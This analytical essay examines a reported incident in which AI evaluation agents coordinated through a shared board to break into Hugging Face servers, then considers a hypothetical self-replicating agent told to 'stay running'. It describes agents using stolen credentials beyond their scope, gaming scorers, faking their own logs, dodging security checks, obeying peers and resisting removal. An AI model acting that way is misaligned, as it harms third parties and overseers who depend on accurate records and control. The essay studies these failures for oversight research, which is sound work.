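The agents often wrote that they were going beyond what OpenAI had asked for. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Another noted that attacking outside systems was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for such awareness and found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the task. That is a small share of the 700 agents, but in these transcripts an honest mistake about scope does not plausibly explain the attack. Anthropic's agents had more reason to be mistaken, because their prompts had wrongly told them they were in a simulation.

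A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third had access to someone else's email account and asked the board whether it should email a researcher to request a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the third agent dropped the idea. It is strange that agents would refuse to send an email while breaking into a company's servers. Perhaps their training had covered social engineering more thoroughly than the use of stolen passwords.

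None of the agents alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents wrote that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. Agents that were conspiring would keep quiet, but so would agents that had learned to finish their work without asking for help, so their silence is weak evidence of motive.

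At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The agents also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, usually because a check was blocking their next step. They seldom wrote about avoiding human attention, although some gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes at Hugging Face. They made no apparent attempt to disguise their written reasoning, which set out their plans.

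The evidence fits the agents knowingly committing a breach to pass a test much better than a plan to escape human control. The greatest risk to an agent with a secret agenda would be a human reading its reasoning, but these agents focused mainly on the risk to their scores.

### Agents that sacrificed their own runs

Some agents hurt their own chances of passing in order to help others, which a wish to pass one's own test doesn't easily explain. The group wanted experiments that an agent could run only by risking its own task, for example by disabling the program it was supposed to break into. Some agents recruited volunteers for these experiments and could be pushy. One volunteer, which had earlier reasoned "We should obey collective", tried to postpone its experiment. Another agent told it that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would save hundreds, and the volunteer apparently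 went ahead.

Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they had nearly used up their budgets or had already seen their flag in a way they thought would disqualify them. One of the latter still had a very large budget but reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

By contrast, one agent backed out of a kind of experiment that it had proposed itself. It had planned to leave behind a script to report on the scorer to the board after its run ended. As its deadline approached, it judged that its flag would probably pass and that the script might hurt its chances, so it deleted the script minutes before submitting. If the agents had cared more about the group than about their own tasks, we would expect more sacrifices from those with something to lose.

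Some of the help still took effort and did not benefit the agent that gave it. Wijk and colleagues saw little free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks, and one left behind a working script while noting that only its peers would see the result. OpenAI had not instructed the agents to do any of this.

To count as an emergent goal, this helpfulness would have to persist when the instructions changed. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so an investigator could give an agent a solvable task, show it the board, and see whether it delayed submitting to keep helping. Nobody has reported such an experiment, and the incident doesn't answer the question either. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Nobody knows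 whether they would have carried on once they had what they needed for the test.

### Peers' messages as instructions

The agents may have made their sacrifices because other agents told them to. Messages from other agents are part of the instruction trail, and on this board they included assignments, deadlines, vetoes and orders to wait. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that originated with it. A researcher pointed out to the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they took peers' messages as instructions. The investigators couldn't pursue this because it was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

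OpenAI offers some support for this reading. It trains its models to divide work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they generalised from this tool to improvised channels. In rare cases during training, agents collaborated through such channels even when the tool was switched off, and training reinforced this behaviour.

But obedience can't be the whole explanation. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the table cited an assignment or a division of labour, and most of the others seem to have read what was going on and joined in. Agents also sometimes disobeyed one another's orders to wait, and one gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. A signature showed which agent had sent an order, but not whether anyone at OpenAI wanted it carried out.

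An agent that followed a peer's order got its aim from its instruction trail, so the aim was not an emergent goal of that agent. But no person gave the group its plan, and no single agent seems to have started out with it. The plan grew out of requests from agents that were stuck. The first message on the main board came from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible and wanted ideas. The same agent later asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials, because it had noticed a restricted dataset that might be useful.

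Reading only one transcript could therefore mislead an investigator. An agent that joined late might seem to be just following orders, while a coordinating agent might seem to be pursuing its own goals. An investigator would have to follow the messages from agent to agent to see that the orders led back to an impossible task.

The proposed causes also call for different fixes. If agents mistook their peers for people with authority, a developer could train them to check where an order came from. If they joined because they wanted to pass, they would have had a reason to cheat even without the board, though they would have had fewer ideas about how to do it. A developer could compare the explanations by rerunning the agents with every message still on the board and a line added to the prompt saying that other agents have no authority to give orders.

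### What training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI used its latest methods to search for misconduct in millions of past runs, including the training runs behind the research model. Cheating had increased during that training. In one example, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it exactly, and received a reward.

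The agents had also learned to probe their surroundings more, especially when a tool was missing or broken. One agent had to set the update time shown on a post on a practice social media site, but the site had no option for this. The agent searched its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly. OpenAI says models received positive reward in cases like this, and that out-of-bounds probing rose during at least one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

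In the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

These findings make a trained tendency plausible, because OpenAI identified both the reward for these shortcuts and the increase in the behaviour. They don't prove that the reward caused the attack. To show that, OpenAI would need to train a comparable model without rewarding the shortcuts and put it through the same test.

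Agents resumed messaging each other after OpenAI erased their earlier messages, which suggests that those messages were not all that kept the behaviour going. OpenAI erased them when it rebuilt the software store on 6 July. The first agents in the outside investigators' transcripts started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and within about 20 hours agents were exchanging messages through the store by a new method. About six hours later, an agent that didn't know about these new messages founded the main board. OpenAI notes that it had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier board existed, so the behaviour may have persisted in the model's weights.

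But the agents still shared a store and many still had impossible tasks, which had encouraged the habit in the first place, so a model without this training might also have found a way to leave messages. GPT-5.6 Sol also joined in. Neither report says how many agents of each model OpenAI had started, so nobody outside the company can work out which model was more prone to the habit.

On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. The weights and this leftover text probably both helped the behaviour persist beyond a single run.

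### The effect of a different prompt

OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside the scope of its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the production harness (the scaffold that customers use) and its system prompt could cut this tendency to less than 1 per cent of the baseline. The production prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The baseline used the short, generic prompts that OpenAI gives research models in evaluations.

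The result is promising but hard to interpret. OpenAI doesn't give the baseline rate, the number of runs or the name of the model. It calls the harness ChatGPT's in one place and that of its coding agent, Codex, in another. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the experiment can't show how much the prompt's wording contributed. OpenAI also says the reduction "can" be that large without saying how often it was.

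If the result holds up, it is evidence against the agent having an aim that persists whatever it reads. It doesn't show that the generic prompt caused the attack, since that prompt didn't ask for one. An instruction can suppress a tendency that came from training, as in the shutdown experiments.

A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when agents can share what they find. Suppose that 10 per cent of agents would attack outside systems under the generic prompt and 0.1 per cent would do so under the production prompt. Among 20,000 agents given the production prompt, about 20 would still attack. In July, a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that hundreds of others then exploited.

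### Is a rewarded tendency a goal?

The agents had a goal by Dennett's standard, on which a goal is whatever reliably predicts behaviour. Assuming that they were trying to get a pass from the scorer predicts much of what they did. It explains why they kept working after they had the flags, why they tampered with records of their actions but not with their reasoning, and why a coordinator lost interest in Hugging Face when it found nothing there to help with the test.

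OpenAI told the agents to retrieve the flag through a specified vulnerability. An agent that cared about using that vulnerability would have reported that the task was impossible. The agents had no instruction to make a failed task look like a success, so someone could argue that this aim was already an emergent goal.

The definition also requires the aim to keep guiding the agent when its instructions change, but the training examples suggest something more limited. The agent that changed the time on a post was after that particular time, and the agent that copied a library was after that library, because their current tasks called for them. What carried over from one task to the next was a trained tendency to use any available route to get the result.

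A trained tendency can still be purposeful. These agents found new ways to reach the same result instead of repeating one fixed action. Some of their methods had precedents, since agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a missing file during training in May. But OpenAI reports no earlier break-in to Hugging Face's live servers, so the July agents weren't merely repeating acts that had earned a reward.

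The hardest case to rule out is an agent whose goal is to get high scores in general. On solvable tasks, it would look like an agent that is simply willing to do the work, because doing the work is usually how to get the score. On impossible tasks, only the score-seeking agent has a reason to fake a result, and these agents tried to fake theirs. The goal of getting high scores would also stay the same from one task to the next.

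OpenAI's prompt test can't settle this, because an agent that wanted high scores might obey the production prompt if it expected a grader to penalise it for going out of bounds. A better test would offer the agent the same shortcuts when it had good reason to believe that nobody would score its work. If it still cheated, that would be evidence that it cheats out of habit rather than from a general desire for high scores.

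Agents helped their peers, which is some evidence against a purely selfish version of this goal, because another agent's pass didn't raise the helper's own score. Overall, the evidence supports a strong trained tendency to get tasks marked as complete, which led to overreach in this case. It doesn't show that the agents wanted anything that would have lasted beyond the test.

### "Byproduct" or warning

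OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a "byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". It blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. The transcripts support the claim that the agents attacked for the sake of the evaluation, but "solve" is too favorable a word for what many of them were doing. By the time of the attack, many thought their tasks were impossible and were trying to make them look solved.

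The two reports also describe the agents' aims differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions and that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". Wijk and colleagues think learning about the scorer was the more important motive, and they found that the agents never achieved their main aim, a general way to fool the scorer. OpenAI's training review also casts doubt on the word "rare". The exact combination may have been unusual, but cheating and probing had both been growing during training.

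In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward says that the agent did what it was asked, cheating along the way, and has "not gone rogue." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research accepts the word "rogue" for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it implies that the model had developed malicious goals. He says that breaking into another firm was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods for passing a test. The article describes a single agent searching for hidden answers, so both men seem to have spoken before the August reports. The transcripts support Hobbhahn's description better, because they show agents acknowledging that they had no permission.

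Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, has since given a much more alarming assessment, which she presents as her personal view. She had expected to find a few agents stealing answers, but found more than a thousand working together on ways to undermine the scoring, some of them to their own detriment. To her, the incident feels more than halfway from the reward hacks publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She also thinks that within another six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

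Cotra's forecast doesn't depend on the July agents having wanted to survive or take control. She says they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but she worries that a similar group could do far worse if it set out to deceive people as well as a scorer. She and Hobbhahn could agree about what the agents wanted in July and still disagree about how much danger they represent. The joint report with Wijk and Greenblatt is more cautious. It attributes the attack mainly to curiosity about the scorer, and leaves open how training produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse.

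### How far to trust the record

The investigation left those questions open partly because of its terms. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering the period from 26 June to 13 July. The break-in to OpenAI's systems, which continued until 19 July, was out of scope. This gap is important because an attack on the launcher's infrastructure is one of the more likely places to find an aim beyond the task, and OpenAI's account of 19 July describes what the agents did without giving a motive.

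OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the outside report. OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, so many of the others appear only in paraphrase. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their substantive claims.

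They spent six days on site over three visits. For the first two, they had at most about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit, and they learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own records. The final set of about 1,300 transcripts covers a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the main board between 7 and 13 July.

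About 7 per cent of those transcripts contain commands or results that an agent faked. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test of the technique, and none hid part of the attack. This is only moderately reassuring, because more skilful fakes would have been harder to find. The agents' reasoning may also be an inaccurate account of their motives, even where nobody has altered it.

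The investigators couldn't question or rerun the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most useful experiments, such as repeating the test without the board or without the impossible tasks.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it summarised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had disguised the change. The investigators didn't notice the model lying, but they aren't confident that they would have.

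This bias could have inflated the count of 97 agents interested in the scorer, because a sympathetic reader may accept an agent's excuse too easily. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, and people or another company's model could check it by tagging the same 100 transcripts again. But the scorer also appears as the main concern in the agents' messages, the verbatim extracts and the assignments that coordinators gave out, so a few wrong tags would not overturn that finding.

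## Why the answer can stay open

OpenAI could at least say which agents were its own and roughly what it had asked them to do. Some investigators will have no launcher to ask. In an invented case, somebody rents a server with cryptocurrency on 1 March and installs a model whose weights anyone can download. They give it a wallet, a memory file and the instruction "Earn money and stay running", and never identify themselves. The agent translates documents and fixes small bugs for pay. By 22 March, 1,000 copies are working on rented servers. Hosting companies start closing the accounts, and by early May only 67 copies are left, most of which move to a new server whenever a company tries to remove them. An investigator then has to say whether the copies move because they have a survival goal of their own or because they were told to stay running.

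Parts of this have already happened. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a catalogue of agent activity on the public internet, has an October 2026 entry on what may be an agent searching historical newspapers, with the note "Model and operator unknown". When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July, it didn't know which model was driving the attack or who was running it, as the software company ElcomSoft points out. OpenAI identified both five days later.

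### An instruction that asks for persistence

If the investigator finds the original instruction on the first server's disk, it will help less than she hoped, because an agent trying to follow it might do much of what these copies did. In the shutdown experiments, staying on was a means of finishing some maths problems, whereas here the launcher asked for it outright. If, to use invented figures, 80 per cent of obedient agents and 80 per cent of agents with a survival goal would change servers under this instruction, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the move doesn't favour either explanation.

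The copies also ignored emails from hosting companies telling them to stop. This is less alarming than it sounds, because an agent that obeyed any stranger's order to stop would be easy to hijack through prompt injection, and a developer might well train it not to. Only the launcher could send an order that the copies had good reason to obey. Sending one would be the best available test of whether the copies were following the launcher's instructions or their own goals, but the launcher may not want to admit to owning 67 rogue servers.

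The other half of the instruction is more useful to the investigator. A copy that spends all its income on hosting is arguably still following orders, but one that has paid for a year's hosting and turns down easy, well-paid work is serving neither half of the instruction. She should look for this behavior before she counts servers.

### Missing logs and an unreliable launcher

Because the copies run the model themselves, no model provider has a record of their prompts. The hosting companies have billing and network traffic records, and perhaps a few disk images. When they closed the accounts, they wiped most of the disks, including the copies' messages and reasoning stored on them.

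In April, two anonymous posts appear. The first writer says they only wanted some odd jobs done and the agent acted on its own. The second claims to have designed an unstoppable AI and is selling a coin named after it. The first wants to avoid a lawsuit and the second wants to make money, so neither account is strong evidence without records to check it against, as was true of the matplotlib operator's account.

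Signing a message with the key to the wallet that paid for the first server would not prove either writer's identity, because the launcher gave that wallet to the agent. The signature could come from the launcher, one of the copies, or a thief who broke into a copy's server. Even the real launcher could lie about everything that happened after 1 March.

### How the instruction drifts

The agent rewrites its memory file as it works, and each new copy inherits the latest version. The investigator recovers four versions.

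| Date | First line of the memory file | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Earn money and stay running. | The launcher wrote it |
| 6 March | Goal: stay running. Earn enough to pay for hosting. | The agent shortened a long file |
| 20 March | Keep at least five copies running in case one fails. | The agent added it after a power cut |
| 10 April | Protect the other copies. Treat closure notices as attacks. | A copy that had lost its server sent it to the rest |

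Each version is an understandable response to the one before, but money was half the aim in the first version and doesn't appear in the last. A copy that starts on 11 April never sees the launcher's words. It may be faithfully following the instructions it has, although no human wrote them.

Limits can disappear in the same way, without any copy deciding to break them. Suppose the launcher's file had also said "spend no more than you earn", and each rewrite had a 95 per cent chance of keeping that line. The chance that the line was still there after 30 rewrites would be 0.95 to the 30th power, or about 21 per cent.

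Something similar happened at OpenAI, where agents tried to swap the impossible programs in their test for altered versions that they could break into. Ajeya Cotra says on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ajeya Cotra*) that the investigators saw no agent succeed in the week they studied. But on her reading of OpenAI's report, agents on 19 July found what earlier agents had left behind and got the swap to work. The project had outlasted the agents that began it and passed to another model through text alone.

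The investigator can test how much the text contributes by giving the 10 April file to an unrelated model. If that model also starts protecting copies, the file is enough to produce the behaviour. She can then give the 1 March file to the original model and simulate several weeks of work. If the file drifts towards self-protection in most runs, but drifts in other directions when another model rewrites it, the original model's training probably contributed.

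Even finding the right text is hard when many copies are writing to each other. Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, says his main takeaway was that good ways of understanding the aims of AI "swarms" don't yet exist.

### Survivors are a biased sample

The investigator sees only the copies that lasted until May. Suppose, using invented figures, that when the closures began, 900 of the 1,000 copies did nothing and 100 changed servers. Those 100 needn't have wanted anything unusual. Their memory files may have happened to include a note on how to switch hosting companies. Suppose also that each week the companies removed half of the passive copies but only a tenth of the ones that moved.

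| Weeks since the closures began | Passive copies | Copies that move | Share that move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 225 | 81 | 26% |
| 4 | 56 | 66 | 54% |
| 6 | 14 | 53 | 79% |

The ratio of movers to passive copies grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, each week. No copy has learned anything or changed its behaviour, yet the group now looks determined to survive. If the investigator takes the survivors as typical, her estimate of how often the original copies resisted will be almost eight times the true rate. The shares would be the same if the copies multiplied, as long as both kinds did so at the same rate.

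Selection can go further if copies pass on their notes with small changes. A copy with slightly better notes on switching companies lasts longer and leaves more descendants, which inherit those notes. After enough rounds, the notes could read like a long-term survival plan that no copy devised. So far this argument rests on arithmetic, and researchers are not known to have observed the process in escaped agents.

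The survivors do resist removal, and they are no safer if selection explains why. Selection also doesn't explain why 100 copies moved in the first place. Because the weights are public, the investigator can use surviving disk images to rebuild the copies as they stood on 22 March and run them many times. If about 10 per cent change servers when somebody closes their accounts, selection can explain the rest of the pattern. If 80 per cent do, she needs another explanation, and the model's training would be an obvious place to look.

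### What better records could settle, and what they couldn't

Somebody could have recorded the answers to some of her questions. A message log would show whether the launcher sent further orders in March. A version history would show who wrote the line about closure notices, and disk images from the first week would show how the early copies behaved.

The records would have to be kept somewhere the copies couldn't reach, since each copy has full control of its own server. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current models are still fairly bad at concealment and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. He argues that when an agent may be an adversary, investigators should treat its transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and should protect the software that records them as carefully as they would any security system. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast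 that more than a dozen agents helped develop the method behind the faked commands in the Hugging Face transcripts. The investigators could spot the fakes because the agents mentioned them in their reasoning.

Even a complete and accurate log wouldn't settle whose aim "protect the other copies" is. Some people would say it is the launcher's. When a shop owner tells a manager to keep the shop profitable, the prices the manager sets are part of carrying out that order. In the same way, a launcher who gives an agent a wallet and a vague order has delegated the details. Others would reply that hundreds of plans would have fit the order, most of them involving no copies, and that the aim belongs to the agent because the model picked this one. The model's developer also has a share in the aim, because training shaped how the model fills in a vague request.

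Defining an emergent goal as an aim that no instruction supplied doesn't settle the question, because people disagree about what an instruction covers. "Stay running" surely covers paying the hosting bill, and it may cover keeping a spare copy. It is harder to argue that it covers treating closure notices as attacks, but the entries in the memory file moved toward that in small steps, and there is no obvious point at which the aim stopped being the launcher's.

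It is more useful to ask whether the copies would drop the aim if the launcher withdrew the order, whether another model would have read the order the same way, and whether the launcher could have foreseen the result. Two people could agree on the answers and still disagree about whose aim it was, but very few decisions would then depend on resolving that disagreement.

### What would persuade other people

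An investigator who has reached a conclusion may still have to convince people who would lose money by acting on it. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, asked whether catching a model trying to escape would persuade its developer to stop using it. He imagined a company whose models already did most of its research, and whose staff caught one of them writing code that would let it run unmonitored. Colleagues could argue that this was a fluke, perhaps a model acting as an evil AI, and that switching it off would let a competitor take the lead. Shlegeris thought this argument might well prevail, even after the model tried again.

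The view that a company might keep deploying a model that has demonstrably tried to escape is surprisingly pessimistic. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* acknowledges that asking the company to stop can seem an absurdly weak request. Redwood's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* nevertheless plans for developers who knowingly deploy scheming models, though it says they would plausibly at least put far more of their resources into reducing the risk.

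The colleague who blames role-play may be acting in good faith. People have attributed many alarming acts to persona files, contradictory prompts and contrived tests, sometimes correctly. But an explanation of this kind is nearly always available, so a company that wants to carry on can usually find a respectable reason to do so.

Events in 2026 are the best reply to Shlegeris so far. OpenAI deactivated the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by late September the company had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while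 Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed.

Developers are evidently willing to make some sacrifices. But OpenAI had never meant to release the research model, it kept GPT-5.6 Sol running, and the attack was already public. Shlegeris was asking about a case where a company internally catches an attempt by a model it depends on. Nobody outside the companies knows how often that has happened or what the companies did in response.

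In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Greenblatt (2025) argues that evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand if it is to persuade them to take strong action that requires large sacrifices. He imagines a tool that reads a model's internal states and flags a proposed action as having terrible consequences that are unlikely to be accidental. If people can't see how the action would cause the harm, even after an explanation, he doubts that they would make large sacrifices to prevent it, however well tested the tool was. He has the same doubt about a deception detector that fires at suspicious moments.

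Greenblatt sees other uses for such tools. They can help researchers find a situation in which the model visibly does something terrible, although enough searching might make any model look bad. They can also support one interpretation of an act over another, guide staff who already believe the result, or trigger a commitment the company made in advance.

Readers of the essay raised several objections. One compared internal signals to EEG recordings, which doctors act on before a patient has outward symptoms because the link between the pattern and the illness is well established. People might trust a deception detector in the same way if it had matched known cases of misconduct often enough. This seems right in principle, but somebody would first have to collect those cases, which are themselves behavioural evidence. Greenblatt expects that it would take many of them, in models that companies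 have released, to make much difference. Another reader thought the distinction between internal and behavioural evidence mattered less than it seemed, because a researcher who really understood a model's internals could produce a behavioural demonstration.

Another criticism was that Greenblatt relies on intuition when he could have looked at how governments came to act on tobacco or ozone-depleting chemicals. Greenblatt also says that behaviour may not be enough, and one reader recalled that Google's Gemini had told an innocent user to kill himself, which made the news but seemed to change little. Another reader replied that policy people in Europe still cite the case.

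If Greenblatt is right, the evidence that persuades people can differ from the evidence that identifies a goal. Film of 53 copies fleeing from server to server would alarm almost anyone, but it would be nearly worthless as evidence of an emergent goal because the agent was instructed to stay running. A few hundred reruns from the original files would provide much better evidence of the cause, though few people would watch them.

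### METR's proposal for independent investigations

Soon after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead each investigation or at least review it closely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out the questions METR wants answered.

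Some of these questions are about what happened: which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed over time, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The rest are about causes. Investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it appeared suddenly, and judge whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause.

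The access METR asks for follows from those questions. Investigators would need to

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct what happened
- interview staff
- search the training data with automated classifiers, for instance to count how often similar incidents occurred during training.

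For a more thorough answer, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model behaves. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also allows for narrower early investigations that establish the basic facts.

Companies have accepted some of this. METR's investigation at Anthropic runs for eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face inquiry were tighter. Both companies have also promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside the company with access like an employee's.

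These arrangements are voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still largely control what outsiders see and publish. Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company they assess. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that U.S. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to make incident reporting mandatory.

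METR's plan works best when one cooperative company has trained the model, launched the agents and kept the logs. In the invented case, the investigator can run the model without asking anybody, but she has no transcripts and no staff to interview. The developer could let her search the training data, but that company may be in another country and had nothing to do with the launch.

### Different decisions need different evidence

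People who have to respond to the 67 copies don't all need the same answer.

| Decision | What somebody has to establish | Verdict needed on the agent's motive |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the agent | The copies are doing harm or may soon do so | None |
| Hold the launcher responsible | Who launched it, what they asked for and what they could have foreseen | Little |
| Retrain the model | The model tends to act this way under many prompts | Some, enough to blame a trained tendency |
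| Conclude that AI systems form goals of their own | Neither instructions, rewarded habits nor selection explains the aim, which persists when instructions change | The most |

A hosting company can decide whether to remove a copy of an agent by comparing costs. Let p be the probability that the copy is harmful, C the cost of removing a harmless copy and L the loss from leaving a harmful one alone. Removal is worthwhile if pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently if p > C/(C + L). If C is £50 and L is £4,950, the company should remove the copy when p is above 1 per cent. The formula doesn't include the agent's motive. Hugging Face likewise shut the intruders out before it knew whose they were.

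Motive could still matter to how a company removes the copies, since a copy that is trying to survive may have prepared for removal. It is safer to assume that some have. The companies should coordinate and remove all the copies at once if they can, because removing a few each week left the most resistant ones behind. They should also save the contents of the disks before wiping them.

Official categories can delay containment if responders try to classify an incident first, which they don't need to do. In October 2026 three American agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published voluntary practices on "control incidents". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes these as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach limits on their task or on human oversight without an operator or adversary directing them. In the invented case, nobody could say in March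 whether the label applied. The article suggests that incident reports record the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. A hosting company could fill in most of that on the first day and classify the incident later.

To hold the launcher responsible, a court would first have to identify them. It could then ask whether a sensible person would give an unsupervised agent a wallet and an open-ended order. If not, it may not matter much whether the agent later developed its own aim, unless nobody could have foreseen that. In common-law countries, a civil claim needs only to be more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

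Companies that launch their own agents may face the same questions. In SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko says that once a victim of hacking by AI agents files a criminal complaint, prosecutors must investigate, and must indict if an offence is plausible. Prosecutors in many countries have more discretion, but his point doesn't depend on the agent's goals.

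A developer considering retraining its model needs to know whether the behaviour comes from the model or from a chance feature of one memory file. Reruns from the original files, with varied instructions, would be good evidence, but the 67 survivors are a selected sample and would be poor evidence. The developer doesn't need to decide whether to call the tendency a goal, because it can change the training and measure the result either way. With an open-weight model, however, retraining improves only the next version, and people can keep launching the one they have already downloaded.

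The conclusion that AI systems form goals of their own requires much more. To raise the probability for a single agent from 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) to 95 per cent (odds of 19 to 1), an investigator needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 171. Two independent acts with a ratio of 30 each would be more than enough, but a thousand changes of server with a ratio of 1 would not change the probability at all. A claim about AI systems in general would also need the same result with other models and launchers, preferably obtained by investigators who don't work for the developer.

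In the invented case, the launcher asked for the behaviour that would otherwise be the best evidence of a survival goal. Even a perfect log of the ten weeks might therefore not make the investigator 95 per cent sure whether the agent had such a goal of its own. The hosting companies could still switch off all 67 copies without waiting for her to finish.
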